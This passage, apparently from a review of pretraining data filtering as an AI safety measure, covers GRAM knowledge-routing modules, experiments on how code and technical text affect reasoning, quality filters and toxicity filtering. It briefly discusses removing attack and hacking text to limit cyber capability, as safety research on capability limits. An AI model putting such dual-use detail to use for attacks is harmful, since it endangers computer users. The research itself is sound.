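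That depends on which labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, so the unlabelled virology papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier misses the documents that look least like its target, and absorption may work less well on those. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, routing a few words also affected related ones, which is encouraging but far from a realistic test.

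With good labels, GRAM roughly matches filtering, and there is little sign of a flatter frontier. The developer does get several models for the cost of training one. Letting the ordinary network learn from dual-use text more often improves the general model but weakens the isolation. When Roland and colleagues varied this from never to always in a story model with 26 million parameters, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the removed topics.

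These methods also can't separate knowledge that both harmful and legitimate uses require. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and deleting it from the model also takes it away from legitimate users. Cloud and colleagues say only that routing may make the tradeoff between safety and capability more efficient.

GRAM avoids some of the capability loss but adds engineering demands. Its four modules add about 197 million parameters to an 800-million-parameter model, so the full version takes up about a quarter more memory. The developer also has more settings to tune, and Roland and colleagues expect that frontier developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

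Post-training is the largest unknown. Nobody has yet turned a GRAM model into an assistant, and it isn't clear which parameters should change when the example conversations mix general and dual-use knowledge. If the ordinary network learned from answers that the virology module had helped to produce, some virology knowledge could spread from the module into that network. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that GRAM isn't used in any of the company's production models, and adds that "we're not sure it ever will be."

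## Ablation experiments: how code affects reasoning

A developer who wants a model that can't break into computers could remove text about attacks from its training data, or go much further and remove all computer code. That model couldn't program, which is a large loss, and the loss would be larger if code also teaches models to reason about other things, as many researchers have suspected. This is plausible because a program is a series of exact steps in which later lines depend on earlier ones. Since 2023, several groups have tested the idea by training models with different amounts of code.

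### Early comparisons

The suspicion that training on code improves reasoning comes partly from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot compared the versions whose names ended in -001 with the later -002 versions, which were better at multi-step problems. They speculated that code in the training text was partly responsible.

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) explains why such comparisons can't settle the question. Developers change many things between versions and often don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell which change caused an improvement. Comparing open-weight pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama doesn't isolate the effect of code either, because Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so it was trained on more data overall.

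In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code. They compared it with two existing models trained only on text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
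| Legal exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| School science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |

The model with code beat the text model of the same size on all four tests, but this is weak evidence. The logic scores are consistent with a test of only 22 questions, which would mean the model with code got one more right. The two text models also scored almost the same, although one is five times larger. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text models on about 26.5 billion, and that some of their training settings differed.

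The advantage also faded with further training. Ma and colleagues trained both smaller models on the same set of instructions, some of which involved code. The two models then tied on logic, while the one that had seen code in pretraining was one point ahead on the legal exam and about 1.5 points behind on both science and analogies.

### Varying the share of code

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters on the same amount of data, 200 billion tokens each. Code made up between 0 and 100 percent of the tokens, and ordinary text made up the rest. The table shows the relative change in score from the model without code, so a gain of 3.4 percent turns a score of 50 into 51.7.

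| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Still about level with the lower shares | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

A model trained without code scores about 3.3 percent lower on reasoning and about 3.5 percent higher on world knowledge than one trained on the 25 percent code mix. That is a small loss for such a drastic filter, except in programming, where the score falls to zero.

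The order of training mattered more than the amount of code. In a second set of runs, each with 400 billion tokens, a model trained on equal parts code and text throughout scored 3.2 percent higher on reasoning than a text-only model. Another model trained only on code for the first half, then on text with 10 percent code. It scored 8.8 percent higher than the text-only model, though its overall share of code was similar (55 percent). The paper's headline gain of 8.2 percent came from a third model, which started with an equal mix and then switched to mostly text. Aryabumi and colleagues did not compare the two-stage models with a text-only model trained in two stages, so the schedule itself may account for some of the gain.

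They also annealed the third model on 40 billion tokens of selected text. When a fifth of this text was code, reasoning improved by 3.6 percent and world knowledge by 10.1 percent. Without code, reasoning did not improve, and world knowledge improved by 3.1 percent. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that crude filtering of biology text did most of its harm during annealing, so developers should probably be most careful about removing code at this stage.

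Two of the paper's other results are less solid than they look. In comparisons judged by a language model, models trained with code beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points. But with only 200 prompts, that margin is about 13 answers and could easily be chance. The 2.8-billion-parameter results compare only the three kinds of model trained on code, so they don't show how much a text-only model of that size would lose. The technology news site VentureBeat quotes the researchers as expecting their findings to hold for larger models. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it.

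### Which tasks code helps

Petty and colleagues used even smaller models, with 374 million parameters, but a more careful design. They trained every mixture five times from different random starting points. In one series, each model trained on 132 billion tokens in total, of which 0 to 90 percent were code. In the other, each model trained on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to 132 billion tokens of code.

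Code helped most clearly with structured output and arithmetic. One task was to turn English sentences into logical formulas, including harder sentences with unfamiliar structures. On those harder sentences, a straight line fitted to the results rises by 14.7 percentage points in the first series and 16.5 in the second as the share of code goes from none to all. On multiplication and other arithmetic with many digits, accuracy in the first series peaked when 40 to 50 percent of the tokens were code.

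More code in the training data lowered accuracy at rewriting active sentences as passive ones, finding the common root of a group of words, working out what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions. These losses appeared even when the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English can't fully explain them.

Across the many non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large public collection, training on code widened the spread of results and raised the top quarter of results, but the average change was not statistically significant. Code seems more likely to have taught some particular skills than reasoning in general.

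Real training mixes contain less code than many of these models were trained on. Aryabumi and colleagues put the share at 17 percent for Meta's Llama 3. If the first of the two fitted lines also holds for far larger models, which nobody has checked, removing that much code would lower accuracy on the hard logical formulas by 2.5 points. This task is one of those that benefit most from code.

### What counts as code

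A much larger experiment seems to contradict the others. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They removed standalone programs but kept pages that mix code with explanation, such as worked problems in finance or science, and they kept the total amount of training the same.

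The model trained with standalone programs was much better at programming, but it scored on average 14.38 percent lower on mathematics than the model trained without them. The two models scored almost the same on simple word problems. The model trained with programs scored 23 percent lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47 percent lower on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. It also scored about 2 percent lower on PIQA and HellaSwag.

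Zhao, Fang and colleagues argue that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from text that mixes code and prose. Aryabumi's team, for instance, counted markup such as HTML and Markdown as code, and those files contain a lot of ordinary prose. Some of the team's own results support this explanation. When they replaced 15 percent of the code in a code-only model's training data with notebooks, discussion threads and similar material, reasoning improved by 6.3 percent while programming got worse.

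The text that replaced the code is another part of the explanation. Zhao and Fang's team filled the gap by scaling up all the remaining text, including the mathematics. If code made up 20 percent of the original mix, the model without it trained on 25 percent more mathematical text, which should improve its mathematics whether or not code does any harm. In the smaller experiments, the replacement was mostly general web text. A developer who removes code can therefore offset some of the loss by choosing the replacement well, though the model will still be worse at programming.

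### Which properties of code help

If the benefit comes from the structure of code, other structured text might provide it too. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the useful properties of code by making altered copies of a dataset of 120,000 programming tasks with solutions in ten languages. In some copies they deleted the spaces, renamed the variables or replaced the comments with irrelevant ones. In others, they had a language model rewrite the programs as pseudocode, flowcharts, numbered steps in English or code in an invented language. They then fine-tuned existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, in 3,331 runs.

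Changing the code's structure did more harm than changing its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tests. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, except for teaching models to write programs. Steps written in plain English generally did worst. Even code with misleading comments remained useful, which suggests that the models benefited from regular patterns as much as from correct content.

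The experiment is weaker evidence that code helps at all. For each of 14 base models, the researchers compared no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, fine-tuning on code, and fine-tuning on an equal mix. One of the two options with code came first on 64 percent of the ordinary language tasks, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The 86 percent figure for mathematics and code comprehension is more convincing.

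These results come from fine-tuning models whose pretraining data included code. Fine-tuning on pseudocode might work well only because a model already knows how programs behave, so the results don't show that pseudocode could replace code in pretraining.

### Whether the effect survives post-training

Small differences in pretraining would matter little if post-training erased them. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tested whether such differences survive training on example conversations. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixes containing 25, 35 or 45 percent code, then trained each model on the conversations. Among the smaller models, those pretrained on more code tended to score lower on everyday common sense both before and after the conversation training (correlations of −0.86 and −0.78). Among the larger models,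 those pretrained on more code tended to score higher on science after it (+0.73).

Code may not have caused either pattern. As its share rose from 25 to 45 percent, the share of web text fell from 65 to 25 percent, and the share of reference works and papers tripled to 30 percent. Less web text could explain the drop in common sense, and more papers could explain the improvement in science. The study supports the claim that the effects of a data mix outlast this kind of post-training more strongly than the claim that code causes those effects.

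Reinforcement learning matters more for modern reasoning models. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mathematical text and worked solutions, some written as short programs and some in prose. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school word problems. Each model quickly converged on one style of solution, mostly programs for models with 150 million parameters and mostly prose for those with 1 billion. Small models trained for more passes over one set of solutions written as programs also ended up more accurate.

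So even after reinforcement learning, what the models had learned from code still influenced their answers, though the larger models relied on it less. Every model had trained on some code, so the experiment can't show how well a model trained on none would have done.

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning builds on pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mainly selects among reasoning patterns already present in the pretraining data, and that no new patterns appeared. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess as a test case, a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning quite well. If removing code deprives a model of a useful pattern, reinforcement learning may be unable to restore it.

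Code-style reasoning isn't always better, though. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes language models for mathematics that switched almost entirely from code to prose during reinforcement learning. The switch probably improved their results on two kinds of competition problems and worsened them on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions where code had worked better.

Models can also learn to reason in other ways. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding worked reasoning examples to a pretraining run of a trillion tokens raised mathematics scores by 28.4 percent. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) improved models through reinforcement learning on algorithmic problems that they had to solve without writing code, whereas training on the code itself helped little. However, the model in that study had already trained heavily on code.

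The decisive experiment would be to pretrain two large models, one with code and one without, and give both the same long course of reinforcement learning. No one seems to have run this experiment yet. Existing evidence suggests that part of any reasoning loss from removing code would remain after reinforcement learning, and that good reasoning data could make up for some of it.

### Tool use

The ablations also leave out tool calling, a skill that matters a great deal for AI agents. To search the web or run a command, an agent usually writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with brackets, quotation marks and named fields. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that training on code makes small models much more likely to produce this format. The symbols are common in code and rare in prose, and code also provides many examples of matching brackets and quotation marks.

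Petty and colleagues found no such benefit when they checked whether the brackets in their models' logical formulas matched. But they had first fine-tuned the models on that task for 10,000 steps, which may have been enough to teach the format from scratch. A developer could presumably teach tool calls the same way to a model trained without code, but the model might still be a poor agent over hundreds of steps.

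### Removing text about attacks

Developers want to keep a model's programming ability, so a realistic filter would be narrower. One that removed only low-quality code would probably improve capability. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web code in a code-only model's training data with Python problems whose solutions a program had checked, reasoning improved by 9 percent and programming by 45 percent. They replaced average code with good code, though, which isn't quite the same as removing the worst. Such a filter would not be a safety measure, since a model that programs better is probably also better at hacking.

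No published pretraining experiment seems to have tested removing only text about attacks, which is the option that matters for safety. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers only together with other subjects. *RedSage* (2026) instead trained a model on additional security text, including a hand-picked set of 28,637 documents (about 150 million tokens) with accounts of authorised break-ins, hacking techniques and examples of malicious input.

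The experiments on all code can't be used to estimate how much a filter for attacks would lower reasoning, partly because such a filter would remove far less text. If 17 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is code, that is about 2.5 trillion tokens, some 17,000 times as many as in the hand-picked set. The web certainly contains more attack text than that set, but even a hundred times as much would equal only 0.6 percent of the code. If losing all the code lowers reasoning by 3.3 percent and every token counts equally, losing 0.6 percent of it would lower reasoning by 0.02 percent.

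Some tokens contribute more to a model's capability than others. Text about attacks often combines code with explanation, a mix that Zhao and Fang's team credit with improving reasoning. But programming tutorials and technical forums contain plenty of similar text, so the loss of general capability from filtering should still be tiny.

The loss in the adjacent domain could be much larger. Defenders need to know how attacks work, and programmers need to know which mistakes make software vulnerable. The hand-picked set in *RedSage* also contains Linux manuals and lists of common commands, which any system administrator uses. A filter that treated the whole set as dangerous would make a model worse at ordinary technical work, and none of the code ablations measured that ability.

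It is also unclear how much safety the filter would provide. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that data on complex real attacks is hard to obtain, and that security work requires specialised tools that most agents have not learned to use. Removing the little text available might therefore limit a model's hacking ability, although an agent with web access can still look up a tool's manual.

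Hacking also depends on the more general skill of reading a program closely enough to find its mistakes, which a model can learn from ordinary code. To weaken this skill, a developer would have to remove ordinary code too. That would make the model worse at programming, since in Aryabumi's experiments programming scores fell linearly as the share of code decreased.

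## Ablation experiments: how text quality and technical text affect reasoning

Besides code, clear explanations, worked mathematics and scientific papers may teach a model to reason, and a filter for dangerous biology or physics removes some of them. Developers also use quality filters to discard most of the web, which they consider uninformative, and their models usually improve. Safety filtering removes much less text, but it could still harm reasoning because it is likely to remove the kind of text that quality filters keep, such as explanations and papers.

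### How quality filters work

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to predict these scores and ran it over FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens of web pages from the public archive Common Crawl. The pages that scored at least 3 form FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens.

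A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb, scored 33 percent on MMLU and 46 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on ARC. It reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, so the filter let it match the FineWeb model on this test with about one-ninth of the training compute. However, the filter made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages and social media posts.

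A second kind of filter selects text that resembles a good answer to a question. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the rest were example conversations with an AI assistant and popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Keeping the 10 percent of pages with the highest scores produced a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens, this filtering raised the average score on 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

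This work judges text quality almost entirely by test scores, and those scores depended heavily on which examples of good text the classifier was given. A 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when the classifier that selected its training data used the conversations and forum answers as examples, but only 35.7 when the same kind of classifier used Wikipedia. Ranking pages by how many others link to them, roughly as a search engine does, produced a worse model than not ranking them.

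Which dataset does better also depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline at 350 billion tokens each, and reports that FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and school science, while DCLM-Baseline did better on HellaSwag and everyday common sense. But Li, Fang and colleagues found DCLM-Baseline far ahead on MMLU, at 50.8 percent against 37.3 for FineWeb-Edu, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens. The two teams may have posed the MMLU questions differently.

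The choice of web text can change MMLU scores by over ten points, whereas the strict biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues lowered them by 1.7 points. A developer could easily gain more from a better quality filter than they would lose from a safety filter. The safety filter would still reduce that gain, which the developer could keep in full by using the quality filter alone.

Quality filtering shows that labelling a very large corpus takes little compute. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 hours. *DataComp-LM* estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens takes more, at 7,300 H100 hours. A safety classifier of similar size would use a negligible share of a frontier developer's compute.

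### Adding technical sources to web text

Li, Fang and colleagues also ran something close to an ablation of technical text. They replaced a third of the web pages in several datasets with Wikipedia, books, scientific preprints, computer code and StackExchange, a group of mostly technical question-and-answer forums. The table shows the average score on the 22 tests for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

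| Web dataset | Web pages only | One third from the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The extra sources helped when the web text was mediocre and hurt slightly when it was good, likely because DCLM-Baseline already contains many clear explanations, so the replacement removed as much useful text as it added. If so, the model didn't need scientific preprints in particular to do well on these tests.

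The tests mostly cover language and common sense, though, and the team acknowledges that its models were weaker at mathematics and code. It added mathematical text and programs to the training data for its largest run. The 1.2-point drop is also small enough to be partly noise. In another experiment, the team deleted passages that overlapped with MMLU questions, and the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, even though the deletion should have lowered it if it had any effect.

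### When unfiltered text wins

These gains all come from experiments that started with far more text than the model could use, and the filter chose the best of it for a limited amount of training. The starting pool for the 1.4-billion-parameter runs held 1.64 trillion tokens, so the team could discard 98 percent of it without training on any page twice.

In a May 2026 study, Mohri and colleagues fixed the supply of text at about 670 million tokens, drawn at random from Common Crawl, and tested how good a model could become with as much training as it could benefit from. They compared models trained on the whole pool with models trained on what five filters kept.

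| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and others) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many different lengths of time, repeating the text as needed. They measured the average loss on two filtered web datasets and a collection of AI-written text.

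The unfiltered pool was the worst choice when compute was limited. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well when trained on the pool as when trained on the output of the four looser filters, and it showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters up, models trained on the pool overtook those trained on the output of any of the five filters once training had gone on long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the best loss overall, 3.37 nats, even though the test text had itself been filtered. Results on three easy question-answering tests were noisier but followed the same pattern.

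The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million tokens, and it still lost the comparison. The English filter removed 72 percent of the pool, and much of that was presumably ordinary writing in other languages rather than junk.

To test how bad text could get before it did harm, the researchers added two kinds of nonsense text to the pool. The first was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words. It hurt small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew, and a small amount helped slightly. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with these scrambled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the real text eight to one. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together,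 so a model can learn that the two are connected.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A linear network has to learn $\rho$ separate patterns from different kinds of data, but has room for only $r$ of them. The lowest error it can reach is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the $j$-th strongest pattern. The network learns the $r$ strongest patterns and misses the rest. If $r$ is at least $\rho$, the sum is zero, and learning from junk no longer displaces anything useful. Real language models are far more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why Gu and colleagues found that larger models store rarer facts.

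### How far away the crossover is

For a fixed model size, reaching the crossover takes much more training as the pool grows. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool to beat the RefinedWeb version, three passes through the 2-billion-token pool and ten through the 10-billion-token pool. An 80-million-parameter model trained on the largest pool never beat the RefinedWeb version.

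Mohri and colleagues fitted two scaling laws to these crossing points and extended them to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. Both laws predict that the unfiltered archive will beat RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ operations of training compute. This is a very long extrapolation, since the 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point with the 10-billion-token pool at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a billionth as many. Using $10^{30}$ operations for four passes through the whole archive would require a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters.

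Developers train models with far less compute than the crossover requires. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The figure comes from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). It includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but it covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more, as a reply there points out. Mohri and colleagues put the largest known pretraining runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030, which would still be a tenth of the crossover.

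The best filter probably gets looser long before it disappears. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested filters that choose pages resembling test questions. On one web dataset, the best share to keep was

$$F = 0.006\, C^{0.14}$$

percent, where $C$ is the compute in operations. This gives 10 percent at $10^{23}$ operations, and it would reach 100 percent at about $10^{30}$. The match with the forecast of Mohri and colleagues is largely luck. On a second dataset, the best share was already 30 percent at $10^{23}$ operations and grew with the exponent 0.25, which would bring it to 100 percent at about $10^{25}$. Forecasts that differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on the starting text are not much use for planning.

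Repetition explains the trend. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same effect earlier in models that match images with captions. Keeping only a tenth of the data helped at first, but once the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times, training on the unfiltered data gave better results.

A rough calculation suggests that this already matters for large developers. Mohri and colleagues take 600 training tokens per parameter as a current ratio, based on DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 100 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so the model would go through it about 26 times. If RefinedWeb's rules keep 13 percent of the full archive, they leave about 31 trillion tokens, which the model would go through just over three times. Developers also have other text, including code, books and synthetic data, but a developer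 at this scale may well do better with a looser filter than the one that did best in the small experiments.

### What follows for safety filters

The five filters removed at least half of the pool, while O'Brien and colleagues' strict biology filter removed about 8 percent of documents. The unfiltered pool gave better results because it held at least twice, and up to several times, as much text. Keeping the 8 percent that the biology filter removed would give a far smaller advantage. The results therefore don't imply that a light safety filter will noticeably weaken a large model.

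The ablation experiments weaken one defence of crude safety filters, that the harmless pages the filters remove by mistake are mostly worthless. A developer who is already repeating good text in training loses something with each harmless page removed, and pages on topics close to the scientific subject a filter targets are likely to be better than average.

If a large model can learn from pages whose words have been scrambled, it might also learn associations from what remains of a dangerous document after a filter has removed the worst sentences. A gene's name appearing near a virus's name could be enough to teach the model that the two are related. The practical risk is unclear, because Mohri and colleagues measured only general loss and a list of associations is much less than a working protocol.

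Quality filtering can also make safety filtering harder. FineWeb-Edu kept less than 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens, so any kind of text that the filter kept in full would make up more than eleven times as large a share of the dataset afterwards, as would any dangerous papers within it. Penedo and colleagues partly avoided this by asking Llama to favour school-level knowledge over highly technical pages. Even so, their model became better at predicting academic papers. A developer who tightens a quality filter should recheck how much of the remaining text is hazardous.

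### Which documents a model uses to reason

Training a model with and without each kind of technical text would be the most reliable way to find out what the text contributes, but it takes a separate training run for every kind. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. The influence of a training document $x$ on a given answer is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x).$$

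Here $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on the document, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of a measure of how well the model predicts the answer. $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse converts a small change in the document's weight in training into a change in the trained model's parameters.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions were simple ones on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, and linear equations.

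The models depended on particular documents for facts. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The documents that influenced those answers tended to show how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. For questions about slopes, they included a short JavaScript function and a textbook exercise. Each document also mattered less for reasoning than for recall, and this difference was greater in the larger model.

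A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with other slope problems, but there was mostly no such correlation between different kinds of mathematics. The models seem to have learned many separate procedures, which fits Petty and colleagues' finding that code improves some skills and not others.

StackExchange documents appeared among the most influential for reasoning ten times as often as expected from their share of the training data, and other code sources twice as often. Mathematics and scientific preprints also ranked high. But code and StackExchange were just as overrepresented among the documents that made the right answer less likely, so influential documents did not necessarily improve reasoning.

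The method has limits. Ruis and colleagues could examine only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, and their estimates leave out the parts of the network that move information between words. Calculating slopes is also much simpler than research mathematics. They did test the influence estimates by removing influential documents from a smaller training set and retraining the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

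### Adding text rich in reasoning

*Front-Loading Reasoning* found that including worked examples in the pretraining text greatly improved models' mathematics, so removing worked solutions in general would probably make a model much worse at it. Safety filters don't need to do that, because only a tiny share of the world's worked solutions involve dangerous subjects.

The subject of the text may not matter much either. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) studied models trained first on sequences that simple algorithms generate, which contain no facts about the world. Particular kinds of sequence strengthened particular reasoning skills. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model learned more per token from text in formal languages, such as strings of matched brackets, than from ordinary language.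 If technical text helps a model partly by giving it practice with orderly steps, a developer could provide that practice with harmless synthetic text instead, but the model would still lack the methods specific to the removed field.

### Removing one technical field

The filtering experiments on biology, medicine and nuclear physics come closest to a direct test. They are strong evidence that models lose the filtered knowledge.

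Filtering out a field's papers should also remove some of a model's ability to reason within that field. If models learn procedures from documents that carry out the same procedure, as Ruis and colleagues found for simple mathematics, a model trained without virology papers will be worse at planning a virology experiment even when the prompt supplies the facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions using facts from an abstract in the prompt, but designing a study is harder than that.

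Evidence for a wider loss of reasoning is weak. Rathi and Radford saw no visible change in MMLU scores on the other sciences after removing all of medicine from the training data, and medicine is a far larger field than a developer would normally target. The weak correlations between different kinds of mathematics also suggest that most procedures do not carry over to distant subjects. They don't prove it, because a whole field can give a small benefit to everything even when two sets of influence scores are uncorrelated.

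For a high estimate of that benefit, suppose a narrow field makes up 0.5 percent of the training tokens and each of its tokens is worth ten average ones, the same factor by which StackExchange was overrepresented. Removing the field would then be like removing 5 percent of ordinary text. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the loss would rise by 0.002 nats for a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues', trained on as much text. Replacing the field with other good explanations would make the increase smaller.

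Evidence about long chains of reasoning is still missing. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with equal loss could therefore differ in how well they later learn to reason.

The prediction that filtering will do little wider harm is least certain for a field that supplies most of the worked examples of some general method. Nuclear physics papers contain a lot of difficult calculus, but so do papers in chemistry and engineering. Cryptography may be a harder case, since cryptography texts probably contain much of the applied number theory on the web. A developer could look for such cases before training by using an existing model to estimate how much the documents it plans to remove influence answers to unrelated reasoning problems. Ranking a whole corpus for a single question takes about as much compute as pretraining, according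 to Ruis and colleagues, but ranking a sample of a few million documents would be practical.

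## Experiments on toxic text and on writing about AI

The filtering discussed so far aims to keep a model from knowing something. Developers also filter text to change how a model behaves. They may remove insults so that the model won't insult people, or stories about rebellious machines so that it won't imitate them. The two aims differ because a model can't easily work out the steps of a difficult procedure it has never read, but it needs no special knowledge to be rude. A model that has read little abuse may also be worse at recognising it. Removing text can then make a model both less capable and harder to make safe, and the developer would do better to keep the text or even add more.

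### Early experiments with toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults and threats. They removed every document above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. The table covers C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and gives the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

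| Removal threshold | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Least toxic text removed instead | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. It also made the model worse at recognising toxic text, a skill that content moderation depends on, and slightly worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. These losses appeared even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it.

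Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have answered questions less well because they had less text. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8 percent improved the answers. Toxic documents also scored higher on a quality classifier than other documents did, and in C4 they were 2.5 times as long. In the Pile, a dataset that combines 22 sources, books contained the most profanity and were also among the best-rated text, so a toxicity filter discards a good deal of literature.

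The same team removed whole sources from the Pile, one group at a time, and tested models trained on the rest with 27 sets of questions. The drop in scores had little to do with how much text was removed. Removing books, 7 percent of the data, lowered the average score by 2.7 percent, while removing code, 19 percent of the data, lowered it by 0.1 percent. Removing biomedical papers lowered the average by 1.2 percent and the score on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent.

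Removing academic papers raised the score on academic questions by 2.2 percent, whereas removing general web pages lowered it by 5.9 percent. The web evidently covers much of the same material, so deleting an archive of papers may not remove the subject from the training data. The smaller differences are unreliable, though. Scores on common-sense questions fell in all nine experiments, including by 3.5 percent when only 1 percent of the text was removed, which suggests that the unfiltered model's score on those questions was high by chance.

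### Toxic text can make later detoxification easier

Longpre's team measured toxic output before any safety training, but few people use a model in that state. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic training text affects a model that its developer later tries to make polite. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the text, and they trained two models on each mix.

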